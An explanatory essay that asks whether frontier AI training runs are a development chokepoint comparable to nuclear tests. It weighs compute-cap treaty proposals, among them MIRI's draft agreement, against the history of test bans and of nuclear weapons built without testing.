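# Is a frontier AI training run a development chokepoint in the way a nuclear test was?

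## Nuclear tests, training runs and the proposals that link them

A nuclear test is an experimental explosion that releases nuclear energy through a chain reaction. A frontier training run is the computation that produces an AI model at or near the highest general capability reached so far. Since 2023, researchers and campaigners have proposed treaties that would forbid training runs above a certain size, and one of the most detailed proposals cites a limit on nuclear tests as a precedent. The comparison rests on the idea that a weapons programme has to carry out a test and an AI developer has to carry out a large run, so blocking that step holds back everything after it. This could be true of both technologies, of only one, or of only some weapons and some models.

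### Nuclear tests and the treaties that limit them

The United States set off the first nuclear explosion in New Mexico in July 1945. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *What Is Nuclear Testing?* (2023) reports more than 2,000 tests by at least eight countries, including over 1,000 by the United States.

Weapon designers exploded new warheads to find out whether they worked as intended and how large their yield was (the energy released, measured in kilotons of TNT). Other tests measured the effects of nuclear explosions. *Testing in the 21st Century*, by the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, describes underwater explosions that showed what happens to ships and submarines, and explosions more than 30 kilometres up that showed what happens to satellites and communications. Governments also tested existing weapons to see whether ageing warheads still worked, or to check that a fire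 or an accidental drop would not set off a nuclear explosion. Some tests were mainly meant to send a message to other governments.

A nuclear test meant as a political signal takes much less preparation than one meant to produce data. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains US warheads, estimates that it could stage a simple test for political purposes in 6 to 10 months, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. A test of an existing warhead with instruments to collect useful data would take 24 to 36 months, and tests aimed at new capabilities would take up to five years.

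Nuclear weapons come in three broad classes. An unboosted fission weapon gets all its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as uranium or plutonium. The Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombs were unboosted. A boosted weapon adds a little fusion fuel, which releases neutrons that split more of the uranium or plutonium. In a thermonuclear weapon, a fission explosion ignites fusion, which is a main source of the weapon's energy. How much a state needs to test depends a good deal on which class it wants to build.

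Nuclear testing treaties differ in what they restrict. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 forbids tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It arose largely from concern about fallout, after the American Castle Bravo test of 1954 spread radioactive particles over some 11,000 square kilometres. Underground tests stayed legal because the United States wanted on-site inspections to police a ban on them and the Soviet Union refused. The nuclear powers then moved their programmes underground, and testing did not slow down. The 1963 treaty is therefore a weak precedent for slowing weapons development by restricting tests.

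The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 restricted weapons development more directly. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground tests at or below 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. A companion treaty of 1976 applied the same limit to individual "peaceful" explosions, such as those for building dams, so that neither side could use them to hide weapons work. The two governments did not ratify either treaty until 1990.

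The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", whatever the yield. It is not in force, because 44 named states must all ratify it first. At the end of 2025 nine of them stood outside. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States had signed without ratifying, India, North Korea and Pakistan had never signed, and Russia had withdrawn its ratification in 2023. (The common count of eight, which the Takshashila Institution also gives, leaves Russia out.)

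Most states have nonetheless behaved as if the treaty bound them. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and since then only North Korea has openly tested, most recently in 2017. American officials have accused Russia and China of secret tests, which both governments deny. On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would resume testing, which it had stopped in 1992. The Takshashila Institution judged an American nuclear explosion unlikely because the country already has data from about a thousand tests.

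### How a training run produces a model

A developer starts with data and chips. The data are mostly text and computer code, which software splits into tokens (words or pieces of words). A large model trains on trillions of them. The chips are specialised processors, mostly designed by Nvidia and made by the Taiwanese firm TSMC. A frontier run needs many thousands of these chips working together.

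Pretraining comes next. The model starts as a very large set of numbers, called weights, with more or less random values. Given a stretch of text, it outputs a probability for every possible next token. The training program compares this output with the token that actually follows, then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that makes that token more likely. The program repeats this for weeks or months, until it has worked through the data. UA.News, in *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), describes pretraining as the most expensive and time-consuming stage in building a language model.

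A pretrained model can continue a text, but it makes a poor assistant. In post-training, the developer adjusts the weights further through fine-tuning on examples of good answers and through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and the training program strengthens whatever led to high scores. The result is a file of hundreds of billions or even trillions of weights, and anyone who has the file can copy it. Deployment means running the model for users. The computation this requires is called inference compute, and it does not change the weights.

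The usual measure of a run's size is its total number of arithmetic operations, in FLOP (floating-point operations). For pretraining a simple approximation works well:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of active weights (those used to process each token), and D is the number of tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per weight for each token, about two to make a prediction and about four to work out the correction. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported about 37 billion active weights and 14.8 trillion training tokens for its DeepSeek-V3 model, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

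Frontier developers seldom publish enough for this sum, so outsiders have to estimate. They put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶, some 25 times as much. An H100, the Nvidia chip that serves as a common yardstick, performs just under 10¹⁵ operations a second at its rated speed. GPT-4's training would have kept one such chip busy for about 640 years, or 10,000 of them for a little over three weeks. (Real runs fall short of the rated speed and take longer.)

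### Proposals to cap training runs

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a draft treaty on training compute with a "Moratorium Threshold" and a "Danger Threshold", both of which states would have to lower over time as algorithms improved. Governments have since adopted FLOP thresholds that trigger extra duties rather than bans. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ FLOP. President Biden's 2023 executive order set one at 10²⁶ FLOP, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

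The proposal that draws the nuclear parallel most directly comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit whose researchers expect superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would forbid developing artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody knows which step would produce such a system, it would also limit training in general. The table compares the draft's training thresholds with estimates for existing models.

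| Training compute (FLOP) | Threshold or model |
|---|---|
| 10²² | Monitored Threshold: larger runs need a report and approval |
| 10²³ | Strict Post-training Threshold: no larger post-training runs |
| 10²⁴ | Strict Threshold: no larger training runs |
| 3 × 10²⁴ | DeepSeek-V3 |
| 4 × 10²⁴ | DeepSeek-R1 |
| 5 × 10²⁴ | gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model with public weights |
| 2 × 10²⁵ | GPT-4 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | Grok 4 |

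The cap is well below the frontier, at a twentieth of the compute used to train GPT-4 and a five-hundredth of that used to train Grok 4. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) reports that about 30 models had been trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as of 2025, starting with GPT-4.

The definitions are broad. A "training run" is any process that optimises a model's weights, including fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and self-play. "Post-training" has its ordinary meaning but also covers any training on a model older than the agreement, which matters because many such models already exist. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP as of mid-2025. The weights of many are public, so no agreement could stop people from using them. Scher and colleagues think an agreement might still stop large modifications, which is the purpose of the 10²³ FLOP limit.

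For a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to hand over its training code and an estimate of the total FLOP, and give the coalition's technical body supervised access to the data. American and Chinese inspectors, both on site, would have to approve the run in writing before it began. The technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if it saw worrying capabilities. An earlier draft, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, was less strict about approval. Under its *Article IV*, thirty days without a response from the supervising agency counted as approval unless the agency gave notice that it needed longer.

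MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why the agreement limits training compute rather than capabilities. MIRI's researchers would rather limit capabilities directly, but a developer learns what a model can do only after training it, and by then a dangerous model would already exist. FLOP can be estimated before a run starts. The paper describes the specific thresholds as guesses. Nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take, and the researchers chose a low cap partly because algorithms do more with the same compute each year.

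A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs around a million dollars, which many organisations can afford. The draft therefore requires any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (about $500,000 in 2025) to be kept in a monitored facility. At their full rated speed, sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and 730 days to reach 10²⁴. Real runs would take longer.

Scher and colleagues mention the 1963 treaty only in a footnote and rely instead on the 1974 test ban, which capped tests at 150 kilotons. They think it hindered, "at least somewhat", the development of larger warheads for destroying cities, and they see a parallel in AI, where, as of mid-2025, more capable models took larger training runs. The test ban and the proposed cap on training runs do look similar, since each leaves smaller experiments legal and rests on the assumption that the more dangerous product needs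 the bigger experiment. The other precedents for the cap, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the START treaty of 1991, show that states will accept limits below what they already have. But those treaties limited finished weapons (ships, warheads and missiles), so they offer little evidence about blocking a step in development.

The drafters also do not think that a cap on runs would be enough. MIRI writes that large training runs "are not the only source of rapid gains in AI capability", and Article VIII would restrict research into more efficient training methods, better AI chips and training spread over many locations. This is a considerable concession, because the agreement could leave research alone if large runs were an unavoidable step.

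Other proposals target the hardware. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) outlines a "Compute Pause Button", a system for halting all training above a compute threshold. It would combine technical controls inside the chips, such as a built-in ceiling on FLOP; traceability, with a global registry of chips and checks on who buys them; and regulation, with export controls and production quotas. An expert panel would revise the threshold regularly, and would lower it when a model reached a known level of performance with less compute than before. The paper's nuclear model is the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors, and its chokepoints are places in the supply chain where chips are made, shipped or rented out.

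*Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, written by a group of researchers in Mint, goes further and proposes a "hardwired pause". Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make only chips that can run approved ones. The article estimates that an evader would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years to get significantly beyond OpenAI's Astra, one of the strongest models of 2026.

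A chokepoint in the supply of chips is different from a chokepoint in development. Governments might control every advanced chip in the world and still gain little if developers could reach the same capability without a training run that needs so many chips.

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI developers signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to "pace" automated AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) interprets this as controlling when AIs above a given capability level are created, which limits results rather than FLOP. On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits that developers would promise not to cross until they could better monitor and understand their models. He would base the limits partly on perplexity but named no figure (The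 Straits Times, *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Unlike a compute cap, a perplexity limit would bind a developer who achieved the same predictive ability with fewer FLOP.

None of this is law in the United States. In September, Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that America must stay ahead of China (Hsiao 2026, *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*). Later that month, he and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on controls and audits, but it does not legally require the signatories to change their behaviour (Homeland Security Newswire, *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*).

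On 30 November, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He thinks a complete halt is neither feasible nor desirable. But he wants the authorities to be able to stop the training of models that reach a given capability level without meeting the matching safety standard, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). He also wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the next one.

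In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January 2027, to improve security and alignment. The company is thus voluntarily and briefly delaying the step that a compute cap would forbid. Its smaller research experiments have continued. UA.News reports that Amodei expects them to make up for some of the delay, but by no means all of it.

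## What makes a step in development a chokepoint

A chokepoint is a step in developing a given capability that is hard to avoid, because every alternative is much slower, more expensive or less certain to work. Engineers with unlimited time and money can avoid almost any step, so the strength of a chokepoint depends on how much worse the best alternative is.

The strength of a chokepoint has three measures. The ceiling is the highest capability a developer can reach without the step. The delay is the extra time that the best alternative takes. The penalty is the extra money that the alternative costs, or the extra risk that the product fails. A step can be a strong chokepoint by one measure and a weak one by another. Suppose a government skipped nuclear testing and finished its warhead on schedule and on budget, but with a one-in-three chance that it would fail. Testing would have saved that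 government no time, but it would have been very valuable for reducing the risk of failure.

All three measures need a fixed target. For nuclear weapons the target is a class of weapon, since a test may matter little for a crude fission bomb and a lot for a compact thermonuclear warhead. For AI it has to be a stated level of capability, such as "as capable as Grok 4" or "more capable than any model that exists today". "The frontier" is not a fixed target because it moves with the best models. If every developer stopped at 10²⁴ FLOP, the best model under that limit would be the frontier, and nobody would need a larger run to reach it. Matching an existing model and surpassing every model are also quite different targets, because a developer can learn from the model it is trying to match but has nothing to copy when trying to surpass them all.

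### Bottlenecks, monitoring points and red lines

A quick step with no good alternative is a better chokepoint than a slow step with easy alternatives, so the best chokepoint may not be the bottleneck, which is the slowest step in a process. In a nuclear weapons programme, the bottleneck is usually the production of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which takes years, while a test takes some months to prepare and a fraction of a second to carry out. An example of a slow step with easy alternatives is connecting a new data centre to the electricity grid. This may take longer than the training run planned for it, but the developer can bring in generators or rent chips elsewhere.

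A monitoring point is the step that outsiders can see most easily. Training compute is a fairly good one, according to War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative*, because data centres and their power supplies are large physical objects. The article considers a deal in which the United States and China tell each other about their large runs in advance. It describes this as a weaker bargain than a cap on capability, but still useful because it makes surprises less likely. Such a deal can be worth having even if large runs are a poor chokepoint. But regulators may also target a step because it is easy to see, whether or not much depends on it.

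A red line is a limit that the parties agree on, and they can draw it anywhere. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a comprehensive test ban, and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could tolerate, and neither was derived from seismology, as War on the Rocks points out. The limits of 150 kilotons and 10²⁴ FLOP are red lines too. A red line holds up development only if it is drawn at a chokepoint, because anywhere else developers can do the work another way.

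### A hard case: the late-stage drug trial

Before a company can sell a new drug in most countries, it has to run a late-stage trial, which typically compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. The trial looks like an ideal chokepoint because it is expensive, comes near the end of development and has a clear start and finish.

A drug already exists when its clinical trial begins, and it will work or fail in patients whether or not anyone runs the trial. Until 1962, American law did not require proof that a new drug worked. Army doctors were using penicillin widely by 1944, before the British streptomycin study of 1948, which historians usually count as the first modern randomised trial.

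How strong a chokepoint a clinical trial is depends on the target. The trial is a very strong chokepoint if the target is a drug that a company may legally sell, with a few exceptions for emergencies and dying patients. It is a weak one if the target is just a substance that cures the disease, but it still matters because without it nobody knows how well the drug works or how often it does harm.

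A step that comes late and has a clear start and finish is convenient to regulate, but it may not be necessary. A drug trial is necessary because the law requires it, which is enough to bind a company that has to sell its product openly. A legal requirement would not stop a state from building a secret warhead, or a developer outside a treaty from building a powerful model for its own use. The step can constrain them only if physics or engineering makes it necessary. Otherwise the argument for a cap is circular, since developers would have to go through the large run only because a treaty required it.

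### The argument, premise by premise

The case for capping training runs has four premises and a conclusion, and each has a nuclear counterpart.

| | Training runs | Nuclear tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Necessity | A model of the target capability requires a large training run. | A weapon of the target class requires a nuclear test. |
| 2. Discreteness | The run is a separate, identifiable event. | The test is a separate, identifiable event. |
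| 3. Timing | The run comes before the dangerous system exists. | The test comes before a usable weapon exists. |
| 4. No substitute | No other activity reaches the same capability in the time that matters. | No calculation, simulation or smaller experiment delivers the same weapon in the time that matters. |
| 5. Conclusion | Limiting large runs limits AI development. | Limiting tests limits weapons development. |

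Necessity and the lack of a substitute need different evidence, though they can look like the same claim. In practice, people argue that very large runs are necessary because the strongest models have come out of them. The lack of a substitute is a claim about what developers would do if those runs were banned. What they do now is poor evidence for that, because a developer who is free to do a large run has little reason to look hard for anything else. The nuclear record has the same weakness. More than 1,000 American tests show that the United States found testing useful while it was allowed, but they don't show how far its designers would have got without it.

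A nuclear explosion is clearly a discrete event, but there is a dispute about what a training run includes. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, notes that people disagree on whether a threshold should count only the compute used for pretraining or also the compute used for post-training and for running the model. A developer could stay under a cap by one method of counting and exceed it by the other.

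Supporters of a cap care so much about timing because everything after the training run is harder to control. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives the usual estimate that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but that a single cluster of only a few chips can then run it. Deleting a dangerous model would not be enough, because ordinary training already leaves many copies of the weights on many chips, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival government that every copy is gone. If a cap fails to stop a dangerous run, there is no comparable later step at which to try again.

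A cap could fail even if all four premises hold, because the dangerous models also have to lie above it. Barnett, who works at MIRI, acknowledges that thresholds work only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters and the models that people can train below the threshold stay harmless. His definition of a dangerous model also includes models that could greatly help to develop a more dangerous one, and models that somebody could modify to do so, so a treaty that adopted it would need a lower cap than one with a narrower definition.

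### Who relies on which premise

Supporters of a cap rely most on necessity and timing. Al Ramiah and colleagues call the total compute used in training a key determinant of what a model can do. That is a weaker claim than saying compute is necessary, because a key determinant can still have partial substitutes.

In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a draft of the MIRI agreement, Scher (2025) compares the timing problem to driving towards a cliff in fog, where the driver should brake early. Scher says the agreement limits research because progress comes from both compute and algorithms, and would continue through one if governments banned only the other.

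MIRI's researchers therefore assert that governments could suppress the substitutes for large runs, not that none exist. The substitutes that worry Scher and colleagues are the steady yearly gain from better algorithms, sudden jumps, and methods other than deep learning that might need far less compute. Their example of a jump is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. By one estimate, it cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

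Suppressing research is very different from limiting runs, because a large run needs thousands of expensive chips in one or more buildings, while research needs only people with ideas and modest equipment. Scher estimates that the top AI companies have 1,000 or 2,000 technical staff, or perhaps 100,000 people if hardware firms and others are included, which he thinks is few enough to keep track of. He concedes that checking on a research ban is one of the MIRI plan's weak points, and that it would get much harder once AI systems did most of the research. The large run may be a natural chokepoint to some degree, but the plan depends on making it a much stronger one by law.

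In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) uses nuclear history to examine whether states could check on one another, which is a separate question from whether a training run is a chokepoint. He reviews three groups of treaties (those against the spread of nuclear weapons, those limiting American and Soviet arsenals, and the test bans) and finds no known major failure in the strongest verification system of each group. He concludes that, with preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying rules on large-scale AI training would be ones that states have managed before.

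An appendix to Baker's study lists what nuclear and AI verification have in common. Much of the equipment has legitimate uses, and the sites that hold it also hold secrets. Rules would have to cover companies as well as governments, in treaties between two states or among many. Verification has to withstand a state determined to evade it, and tracking a physical item, such as uranium or chips, helps. The differences are just as substantial. The world had seen what nuclear weapons do before it negotiated over them, while some AI risks remain speculative. Enriching uranium scatters particles that inspectors can detect at a distance, and AI has no obvious equivalent. AI inspectors might have to rely on code, hardware or the models themselves. One difference makes AI easier to verify, because makers of advanced chips are far more concentrated than sources of uranium. Baker leaves open how much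 inspection AI would need and how many secrets the inspectors would have to see.

Neither list covers whether an AI developer has to do a large run. Baker assumes so by limiting his lessons to development that uses thousands of specialised chips. His study is good evidence that governments could enforce a cap on large runs, but it provides no evidence that the cap would hold back AI. Scher is also careful, citing the nuclear treaties only as proof that governments have done things of this kind before, not that it would be easy.

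One objection from critics is that AI has no clear threshold. A company trying to build a better programming assistant could end up with a model that has dangerous abilities, whereas nobody builds a nuclear weapon by accident. A treaty also can't easily separate the good uses of AI from the bad. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists contrasts AI with nuclear energy, where the United States has sought agreements with nearly 50 countries under which they may run ordinary reactors but promise not to enrich uranium. AI has no such division, because a system that helps chemists find drugs can also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

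Supporters can fairly reply that a law does not need a natural boundary. Legislators can pick a number and err on the low side. The 150-kiloton limit was also arbitrary, and the two governments still wrote it into a treaty.

The other objection, that the required compute keeps falling, is more serious. The 150-kiloton limit could stay the same for decades, but a compute cap has to keep falling, so the rules have to cover smaller and smaller computers. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, and they accept that the size of cluster that needs monitoring falls at the same rate. At that rate, their limit of 16 H100 chips would have to drop below a single chip within three years. Eventually the rules would have to cover home computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt anyone could or should monitor.

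### Buying time and stopping development

"Limiting runs limits development" can mean that a cap on runs delays a capability or prevents it. Delay requires much less, because substitutes for the large run only have to be slower, whereas prevention requires that they never arrive or that governments keep them from arriving.

A simple model shows the gap. Let C be the compute that a capability needs on the day the cap begins, L the cap, and r the factor by which the required compute falls each year. The capability comes within reach of a legal run after t years, where

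t = ln(C / L) / ln(r)

Grok 4 took about 500 times the compute that the MIRI draft would allow. If r is 3, a capability that now needs a run of that size becomes reachable under the cap in about 5.7 years. Barnett cites estimates of r from 3 to 60, and at 60 it takes about 1.5 years. The cap would probably change r. Researchers could no longer test ideas on large runs, which should slow them down, but they would also have strong reason to work on efficiency.

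The formula also explains why MIRI wants to restrict research. As r approaches 1, the delay grows without limit, and at 1 the capability never becomes achievable. Barnett thinks that restraint lasting more than a few months would probably need some restrictions on research.

Whether a delay is enough depends on its purpose. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last decades, because they do not expect anyone to solve the alignment problem soon. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but still be too short. A leaky chokepoint might be enough for the more modest goal in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). The paper calls a limit on large runs "an imprecise approach", since much of the danger will probably come from post-training or from the use of existing models. But it suggests that a limit could slow an international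 race at a time when AI was speeding up its own development, leaving more room for safety work.

A cap can also fail because somebody ignores it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused without China, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without global enforcement, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The agreement they propose would leave existing chips in place so people could keep using today's models. A country that withdrew could therefore start a forbidden run fairly quickly, whereas if the chips and factories were gone, rebuilding them might take a decade or more.

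Partial success is worth less in limiting AI training than in nuclear arms control. A nuclear test ban that restrains all but one or two states still achieves something. Scher believes that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten people everywhere, and by that reasoning a cap on AI training that restrained all but one or two states would have failed.

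## Which nuclear weapons can be built without a test

Some nuclear weapons can be built without a test, though the history of the first nuclear powers can make testing seem necessary. The first five each tested a weapon as soon as they could, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which entered into force in 1970, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear weapon before 1 January 1967.

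Steve Fetter argues in *Reasons for Nuclear Testing* (1992) that the early nuclear powers, apart from the United States, held their first tests as much to tell the world that they had the bomb as to find out whether it worked. No treaty or accepted custom prohibited testing, so they had no strong reason to skip it. If he is right, the fact that they tested is poor evidence that they needed to. Governments that built weapons without testing them provide better evidence of whether a test is necessary.

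### Governments that skipped the test

The first nuclear weapon used in war had never had a full test. Little Boy, which the United States dropped on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, was a gun-type uranium bomb, the simplest kind of unboosted fission weapon. Alan Carr (2020), in *Why wasn't Little Boy tested?*, objects to calling it untested, because scientists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed it, had rigorously tested every component without setting off a nuclear explosion.

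Carr, a historian at Los Alamos, also writes that the scientists knew as a mathematical certainty that the bomb would work, but he was writing 75 years later, with the benefit of hindsight. Zia Mian's *A step toward what?* (2016) collects some signs of confidence from before the bomb was used. Little Boy was ready for combat by early May 1945, more than two months before the first nuclear explosion. In June, a group of Manhattan Project scientists in Chicago urged the government to demonstrate the weapon in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations. They did not mention in their report that it might fail to go off, though this is limited evidence because they were not the people designing it. The strongest evidence of confidence is that the United States was willing to use the bomb.

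The same laboratory insisted on testing its other bomb, Fat Man, which used plutonium. Its designers spent fifteen months trying to make the gun method work with plutonium before giving up in July 1944. They switched to implosion, a harder method, and first tried it on 16 July 1945 in the Trinity test in New Mexico. Kenneth Bainbridge, who directed the test, explained that nobody wanted the first trial to be over enemy territory, where a failure would have lost the element of surprise and might have left Japan with a large amount of recoverable plutonium.

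The Trinity test gave the Americans the confidence to use the Nagasaki bomb. It did not make the bomb more powerful, and a bomb of that design would presumably have worked without the test.

South Africa built a nuclear arsenal without setting off a nuclear explosion. By Mian's account, it finished the first of six uranium weapons in 1979 and the last in 1989, and had enough material for a seventh. They were gun-type weapons like Little Boy, but significantly smaller and lighter. The designers relied on calculations, scale models and trials without a chain reaction. South Africa had also prepared a test site in the Kalahari desert, but it stopped work there in 1977 after the Soviet Union and the United States found out. Because it went on to build the weapons after losing the chance to test, this is the closest thing in the historical record to an experiment on whether tests are necessary.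 South Africa later dismantled all six weapons, so nobody can know for certain whether they would have worked.

Sweden got no further than a design, but Fetter cites a report that its scientists, working on a secret project in the 1950s, had high confidence in the bomb they designed without any test.

Israel's case is inconclusive because too little is public about its weapons and whether it has tested one. It has never acknowledged doing so, or even having nuclear weapons. Fetter refers to many reports that Israel has developed advanced weapons, which would mean that a state can get past the simplest designs without a test. But in September 1979 an American satellite recorded a double flash over the South Atlantic that some analysts believe was an Israeli test. If they are right, Israel is not an example of a state that developed advanced weapons without testing.

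Pakistan may have had a usable bomb three years before its first test. According to a semi-official history that Mian cites, work on the design began in 1983, and in 1995 the air force decided that an F-16 could deliver the untested bomb. Pakistan tested on 28 and 30 May 1998, a couple of weeks after India. Mian thinks that Pakistan might never have tested if India had not. On this account, Pakistan tested in response to India rather than to develop its first weapon, although the tests probably also taught its designers something.

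The best documented of these cases, Little Boy and the six South African bombs, were all gun-type uranium weapons. This is about the simplest kind of nuclear weapon, so their success (or presumed success) does not show that more complicated ones can be built without a test.

### How much each size of test allows

The fullest public analysis of more complicated weapons is in the National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002). The US Senate had refused to ratify the treaty in 1999, partly for fear that other countries would cheat, so a committee of scientists and weapons experts worked out what a foreign state could gain from tests of different sizes. The committee divided states into more and less experienced ones. Experience could mean data from past tests, good instruments, skill in analysis, or help from somebody who had these.

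The table simplifies their main findings. Yields are in tons or kilotons of TNT. A subcritical experiment, which the treaty allows, uses high explosive to shock fissile material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction.

| Yield of the tests | State with less experience | State with more experience |
|---|---|---|
| None (subcritical experiments only) | Simple, bulky, inefficient unboosted fission weapons | The same, plus limited insights into boosted weapons |
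| Under 0.1 ton | Some checks on safety in accidents, with difficulty | Safety checks; unboosted weapons of about 10 tons |
| 0.1 to 10 tons | Safety checks | Unboosted weapons of about 100 tons |
| 10 tons to 1–2 kilotons | Somewhat lighter and more efficient unboosted weapons; with difficulty, compact weapons of up to 1–2 kilotons | Compact weapons of up to 1–2 kilotons; part of the work on a thermonuclear weapon's fission stage |
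| 1–2 to 20 kilotons | Low-yield boosted weapons; eventually some low-yield thermonuclear weapons | Low-yield boosted weapons and some low-yield thermonuclear weapons |
| Over 20 kilotons | Eventually, fully tested boosted and thermonuclear weapons | New types of boosted and thermonuclear weapons |

The first row includes weapons that could destroy a city. The committee thought that a technically competent state could now reproduce the Nagasaki bomb with some confidence and without a full test, although it would be unsure of the exact yield. That bomb weighed 9,000 pounds. With somewhat less confidence, the state might build one of 1,000 to 2,000 pounds, like a bomb that the United States had developed by 1951. An untested weapon therefore need not be as large as the ones of 1945, but the committee expected such weapons to use their fissile material far less efficiently than a tested design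 would.

Very small tests add little for a new nuclear state. They mainly help to check that an accidental detonation would not cause a significant nuclear explosion, and the committee remarked that such a state might not care much about this at first. A test of one or two kilotons would allow modest improvements. Boosting brings the large gain, but the committee believed an inexperienced state would have to test repeatedly at yields well above a kiloton to achieve it.

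One or two kilotons was also about the most the committee thought any state could hope to hide. Other countries would therefore notice the tests that lead to a new class of weapon. This coincidence helps a test ban, which would be much weaker if a state could master boosting with explosions too small to detect.

The table shows that a state could develop every class of nuclear weapon without exceeding the 1974 test limit of 150 kilotons, the nuclear precedent for MIRI's compute cap. In 1995 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, examined classified data from more than 1,000 American tests. They concluded that a useful test of a thermonuclear design would have to exceed about 10 kilotons, a fifteenth of what the 1974 treaty allowed. The treaty may well have hindered the development of very large warheads, and Scher and colleagues claim no more than that. Keeping a state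 from developing thermonuclear weapons at all would have required a limit of around one or two kilotons.

Later events fit the Academy's view fairly well. North Korea had not tested when the committee wrote. It has since held six open tests and claimed that the last and by far the largest, in 2017, was of a thermonuclear weapon. India claimed to have tested a thermonuclear device in 1998, but the National Academy of Sciences noted substantial doubt about this and thought India could make essentially no progress towards stockpiling such weapons without further tests. The committee also said that Pakistan could develop boosted weapons if it resumed testing, but according to a history cited by Mian, Pakistan had already tested five boosted devices in 1998. If that is true, Pakistan tried out a more advanced class of weapon after very little testing, but it still used tests to do so.

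Richard Garwin, a physicist who worked on American nuclear weapons from 1950 and contributed to the first large thermonuclear test, ranked the classes in much the same way in *The Future of Nuclear Weapons Without Nuclear Testing* (1997). He wrote that a state without nuclear weapons could build a gun-type uranium weapon with reasonable confidence. It would have somewhat less confidence in a copy of an early implosion weapon, even less in a boosted weapon, and very little in a thermonuclear one.

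Garwin (2000), in *Maintaining Nuclear Weapons Safe and Reliable Under a CTBT*, adds that even the United States, with its long test record, could not be confident in a new thermonuclear design without testing it. He points out that a state could build a hundred untested thermonuclear weapons and all of them could fail.

His example matters because building more copies is the obvious way to make up for unreliable weapons. If each of a hundred weapons has its own independent one-in-three chance of failing, about 67 of them will work. But suppose that the one-in-three chance is that the design itself is wrong. Then either nearly all of them work or none do, and the chance of having no working thermonuclear weapon stays at one in three however many the state builds. A test can reveal a flaw that all the copies share. (The fission stage might still explode, so a failed thermonuclear weapon would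 not be harmless.)

Garwin thought that Russia and China, as experienced states, might design and stockpile new boosted weapons without testing. The Academy committee was a little more doubtful, and thought that even Russia could not confidently develop new nuclear weapons under a strict ban. Both can be right if a government is willing to stockpile weapons it does not fully trust.

A later National Research Council committee agreed in *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) that countries could develop rudimentary fission weapons without testing, but more advanced ones only if somebody gave them a tested design. Established nuclear powers could probably modify their weapons without testing if they stayed within the range of designs they had already tested. The committee thought that very small tests might help Russia maintain or modernise its stockpile, but were unlikely to give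 it new strategic capabilities beyond its test experience.

A test ban therefore limits a newcomer to simple fission weapons, while a state with hundreds of past tests keeps its thermonuclear weapons and considerable freedom to adjust them.

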